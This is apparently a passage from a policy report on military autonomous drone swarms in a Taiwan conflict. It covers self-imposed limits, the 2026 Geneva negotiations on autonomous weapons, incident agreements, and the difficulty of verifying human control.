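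*Out of Ammo* (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026) accepts that America lacks the industry to match China's arsenal but draws the opposite conclusion from the Belfer Center's warning. Submarines, fighters and advanced missiles take too long to build, and the war with Iran has used up many of the missiles that American plans depend on. Doshi and colleagues think large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons are the most practical way to deny China success, and that American industry could produce them within two years. They cite Ukraine as proof that production can grow this fast. However, Ukraine relied heavily on Chinese parts, so its example does not show that the United States could do the same without them.

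The Belfer Center also wants the United States to field autonomous weapons, despite the arms race it expects. If China wants swarms for an invasion, it will build some whatever Washington does. In Richardson's model, with China's restraint set at 0.4, China stops at 25,000 drones if the other side builds none, compared with 186,000 if the other side also builds. Abstaining would therefore leave Taiwan facing a much smaller force, but with no drones of its own.

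Unless both sides agree to limits, the defenders' best option may be to build drones that provoke China less. If Taiwan's force were mainly short-range coastal drones and this halved China's *k* to 0.25, the model would settle at about 54 for China and 46 for the other side. Both forces would be far smaller than in the earlier race, and the gap between them would nearly close. But China might react just as strongly to coastal drones if its objection is to being unable to invade Taiwan.

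## Limits and agreements that could reduce the risks

A government can make its drones less dangerous without waiting for a treaty by limiting where they attack, what they do when they lose contact, how close they go to the other side's drones, and which targets they may choose. Each limit rules out some attacks, which matters most to a side that needs drones to make up for having fewer ships and missiles.

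### Limits a state can adopt alone

| Limit | Danger it reduces | Main cost | Whether the opponent can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed area and duration | Attacks on ships the commander never considered | Some drones run out of time before finding a target | No |
| Return or shut down when the link fails | Attacks that nobody can call off | Jamming stops the drones | Partly, by jamming a drone and watching it |
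| Minimum distance between swarms | Exchanges too fast for people to stop | Drones arrive later and spend longer under fire | Yes, by radar |
| No autonomous attacks on nuclear forces or their command systems | Fear of a disarming strike | Some conventional missiles may survive too | Only if the drones lack the range |

The simplest way to measure the effect of a limit on search time is to count the extra drones it requires. Suppose a drone has a 40% chance of finding a ship in each half hour of searching. Its chance of finding one in two hours is then 87%. A commander who cuts the limit to half an hour would need about 218 drones to find as many targets as 100 drones would in two hours. At $35,000 each, the extra drones would cost about $4 million, which is little to spend to avoid sinking a merchant ship. But Taiwan could not easily buy them once an invasion had begun.

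A rule that drones must abandon their attacks when they lose contact costs much more. In the earlier example, jamming cut 400 of 500 drones off from their operators. If those 400 turned back, the force would need 2,500 drones to make 500 attacks, which would cost an extra $70 million. It would also need more launchers and crews.

A government could avoid most of that disadvantage by using the rule only before a war. Patrol drones launched during a crisis or blockade would turn back if they lost contact, while drones launched after leaders had confirmed an invasion would continue. Choosing the setting at launch means nobody has to send a new order through jamming. The patrol drones already in the air would be useless in the first hour of a war, but they would be a small part of the force.

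The right distance between swarms depends on how fast an attack could arrive. If a supervisor needs two minutes to check an alarm, drones flying at 50 metres per second must stay at least 6 km away. For missiles flying at 300 metres per second, the distance is 36 km. In a war, a swarm that started 6 km from its target instead of 1 km would spend another 100 seconds under fire, long enough for the laser in the earlier example to destroy 20 drones.

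Of the four limits, keeping this distance most needs an agreement, because one side cannot do it alone. If American drones backed away whenever Chinese drones approached, China could push them out of the strait without firing a shot.

Keeping autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces would hardly limit Taiwan, whose targets are ships in the strait, but it would restrict the United States more. Even a person might be unable to tell China's conventional missile launchers from its nuclear ones, so the safest rule would bar autonomous weapons from attacking either kind. China could then keep firing conventional missiles at American air bases.

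Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement among the leading powers that would restrict encounters between swarms and put nuclear weapons off limits. They thought no state with swarms would accept it, because the loss of military capability would be too great. They are probably right about a rule that kept swarms apart in wartime. Their argument is less convincing for a rule that kept swarms a set distance apart in peacetime, or for one that put nuclear weapons off limits, which a coastal defender could accept with little loss of capability.

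### The talks in Geneva

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. A proposal would pass only 28% of the time if each member had an independent 1% chance of objecting.

In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The wording left open whether the result would be law or advice. The group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so even agreed passages were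 provisional.

The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes its statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text, and the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A commander needs predictability to know what a swarm will do when she gives an order, and investigators need traceability to determine whether the swarm's actions resulted from an order or a fault. RBC-Ukraine reports that the American and Russian delegations also removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before an attack.

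Support for negotiations was still growing. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, 76 states said so, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership.

The Review Conference, which meets every five years, opened on 16 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted the members to agree a treaty within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine. Early in the week, most members supported a less ambitious proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this proposal was weakened. By Friday night it had become an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, delegates saw a version that still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions",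 but Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

The members therefore have until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. The expert group can recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, thinks the outcome lets Russia and the United States veto any later move towards binding rules, though both countries already had that veto before the conference.

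States have gone further in the UN General Assembly, where a single objection cannot block a resolution. A 2025 draft resolution there asked the convention's members only to work towards finishing the experts' text "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiating an instrument, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A government can vote for such a resolution without giving up any weapon, which explains the gap between 163 and 76.

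### What the governments want

Russia opposed any negotiations. The United States was willing to discuss guidelines but not law. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States proposed taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, says diplomats accused Russia of obstructing the talks in bad faith but thought the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept.

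China and Ukraine both expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. China's position matters more because an agreement without China would do little for Taiwan. But a government can support a treaty and still make it nearly meaningless by narrowly defining the weapons it covers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) mentions one influential definition that covers only systems able to expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations. The drones in the hellscape plan would not need that ability. The experts' definition of September 2026 is much broader, and China did not block it.

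Ukraine depends heavily on drones, but RBC-Ukraine reports that the country's manufacturers expect people to keep making the decision to strike, even when reconnaissance drones fly without an operator. A treaty that required a human decision to strike would fit those plans, provided it allowed a drone to finish an approved attack after losing contact.

Reports conflict on whether France and Germany want binding rules. WGCU lists them among at least 50 countries seeking such rules, while Antena 3 reports that they opposed new binding law. Both had supported a working paper submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025), which made the case on behalf of 42 states for negotiating an "instrument". An instrument need not be binding, so France and Germany may have wanted negotiations without wanting a new law.

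Limiting the CCW talks to "lethal" autonomous weapons could leave out an important danger. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists China, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among the states that insisted on this limit. A swarm built only to shoot down other drones is arguably not lethal, yet two such swarms could begin the rapid exchange that Altmann and Sauer fear.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. A treaty can influence even a country that doesn't join. The United States never ratified the landmine treaty, but WGCU notes that over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. However, a country under threat of invasion would have a much stronger reason to keep autonomous drones than the United States had to keep landmines.

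### Smaller agreements

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a voluntary set of principles that the US State Department published in February 2023. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that sixty countries have endorsed it and that it has begun to create shared norms. China and Russia did not join at the start, and it is unclear how much weight the Trump administration gives it. For now, the declaration is more useful for encouraging allies to test their weapons than for preventing a clash in the Taiwan Strait.

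Horowitz's proposal for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement addresses that danger better. His model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on procedures for notifying each other and sharing information. He thinks it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". A new agreement could encourage governments to share information about autonomous systems in the field and to tell each other about accidents. It could build on existing American and Chinese talks about maritime incidents.

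Regular reports of malfunctions would make a country's explanation of a later accident more believable. If Washington had reported a dozen harmless malfunctions over three years, Chinese leaders would have more reason to believe it when it said that another malfunction had killed someone. The agreement could also set a minimum distance between swarms, which both navies could check by radar.

Malfunction reports would have a military drawback, because an enemy could use an account of what confused a drone to confuse it again. Horowitz expects the United States to be especially cautious about revealing such information to China. The two sides could report when and where a malfunction happened and what the drone did, but keep the cause secret. Horowitz also expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, partly because neither side can observe how autonomous the other's systems are.

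The United States and China also announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but it is unclear whether it formally covers weapons. According to Antena 3, the United States told the Geneva conference in November that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met that week. This is encouraging, but it is only the American account of the conversation.

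In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only that decision, so it would not stop either country from sending conventionally armed swarms to look for the other's launchers.

### Two drones that look the same

Any agreement about autonomy would be hard to verify, because an autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one can look identical. Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference may be a single checkbox on a screen. They doubt that any state would let inspectors read the software in its weapons. Even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

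*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors told apart two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked alike from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors identified it by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers can partly work out how a neural network reaches its decisions, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

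Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a single attack drone may switch between human approval and autonomous attack depending on the mission. They want closer oversight of any weapon that relies on machine learning to select targets or to advise on lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it. Inspectors would then not need to know which mode a weapon was in. But the rule would cover a very large number of existing weapons, so governments might accept it as a reason for more testing, though probably not as a ban.

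Inspectors could instead check physical features such as a drone's range or the location of its launchers. Europe's treaty on conventional forces worked by limiting equipment that inspectors could count. But small drones are much easier to hide than tanks, and a country that stored 50,000 of them in ordinary warehouses could show inspectors only half of them. Limits on large, long-range drones would be easier to check, and these drones are also the most likely to threaten bases on the mainland.

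### Glass boxes in a war

Altmann and Sauer propose checking after an attack whether a state had complied with a treaty requiring human control. Relevant weapons would have a "glass box", a secure record of all the sensor and control data that pass between the weapon and its operators. If other states suspected an illegal attack, they could ask for the records, and the accused state would give them in encrypted form to an international monitoring organisation.

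This could work well in peacetime. If an American patrol drone fired on a Chinese coast guard boat, the record could show whether an operator had approved the shot. To guard against tampering, the United States could send the organisation a short digital fingerprint of each day's records. If anyone later altered a record, that day's records would no longer match the fingerprint. Altmann and Sauer suggest blockchain for a similar purpose.

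In a war, records would often be missing for the attacks most in doubt, because a one-way attack drone that has lost its link leaves no record of its last minutes. If the last entry showed an operator marking a tank, and the drone hit an ambulance forty seconds later, investigators could not tell from the record whether the ambulance had driven into the drone's path or the drone had chosen a new target by itself.

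A government could also create false records from the beginning, because software can press an "approve" button as easily as a person can. If the records showed one operator approving 500 attacks in ten minutes, or one every 1.2 seconds, investigators would know something was wrong. But a careful government could divide the approvals among 17 invented operators, each taking a believable 20 seconds per approval.

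Even if there were many attacks, investigators could check a random sample of the records. If 1% of attacks had no human approval, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the investigators would need a complete list of attacks to sample from, and the accused government would keep that list.

Ukraine's system of filming and verifying hits shows that an army can keep records on this scale while fighting. But Ukraine doesn't reward its units for reporting mistakes, and they send the films to their own government. A government fighting for survival would be reluctant to give a foreign organisation records that might reveal its radio methods or its crimes. Glass boxes would therefore be most useful before a war, when a believable record could calm a crisis, and after one, when a court might obtain the files.

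### A ban, partial limits or no new rules

Altmann and Sauer argue for a comprehensive ban on autonomous weapons because they consider weaker options inadequate. They say a state could easily break a temporary halt, since so much of the technology is civilian, and a voluntary code based on the law of war would do nothing for strategic stability. They think governments should act before a leading country deploys autonomous weapons, because others would quickly follow. As a precedent, they cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which prohibited one use of lasers without restricting the technology elsewhere.

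The strongest objection to a ban is that it could help the larger side even if everyone obeyed it. If human approval were required and the links were jammed, the defender in the earlier example could use only 100 of its 500 drones. An invader with more ships and missiles would depend less on autonomous drones, so it would lose less from a ban. Cheating would make the imbalance worse. It is also partly too late to act early, since Russia has reportedly used drones that choose their own targets. Countries could give up blinding lasers more easily because none of them was counting on the lasers to stop an invasion.

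Many campaigners want less than a complete ban. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, takes a similar position, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026). Such rules might still allow a predictable drone that attacks landing ships inside a fixed area, even though each ship carries hundreds of people.

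Partial limits let governments reduce a particular danger without giving up more than they find acceptable. The United States and China could agree to keep their swarms 6 km apart in peacetime without agreeing on how a drone should choose a target in war. The main objection is that a state would abandon such limits when following them put it at a disadvantage. A government about to lose Taiwan would change its drones' settings, and nobody could stop it. This is a serious weakness once an invasion has begun, but limits could still prevent a false alarm or mistaken attack that would start a war neither side wants.

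Opponents of new rules say existing law is enough. International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons and requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A new treaty might restrain only the governments that obey it, and the technology it covers could be obsolete by the time negotiators finish. Horowitz argues that militaries also have their own reasons to avoid weapons they cannot control.

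The law of war mainly governs whom and what a military may attack, and how. It does not set how far apart two navies at peace must keep their swarms. Two swarms could destroy each other over open water, with no civilians nearby, and bring their countries close to war without breaking any rule that protects civilians. A government that rejects new law on weapons could still sign an incidents agreement to reduce that danger, without first settling what counts as an autonomous weapon.
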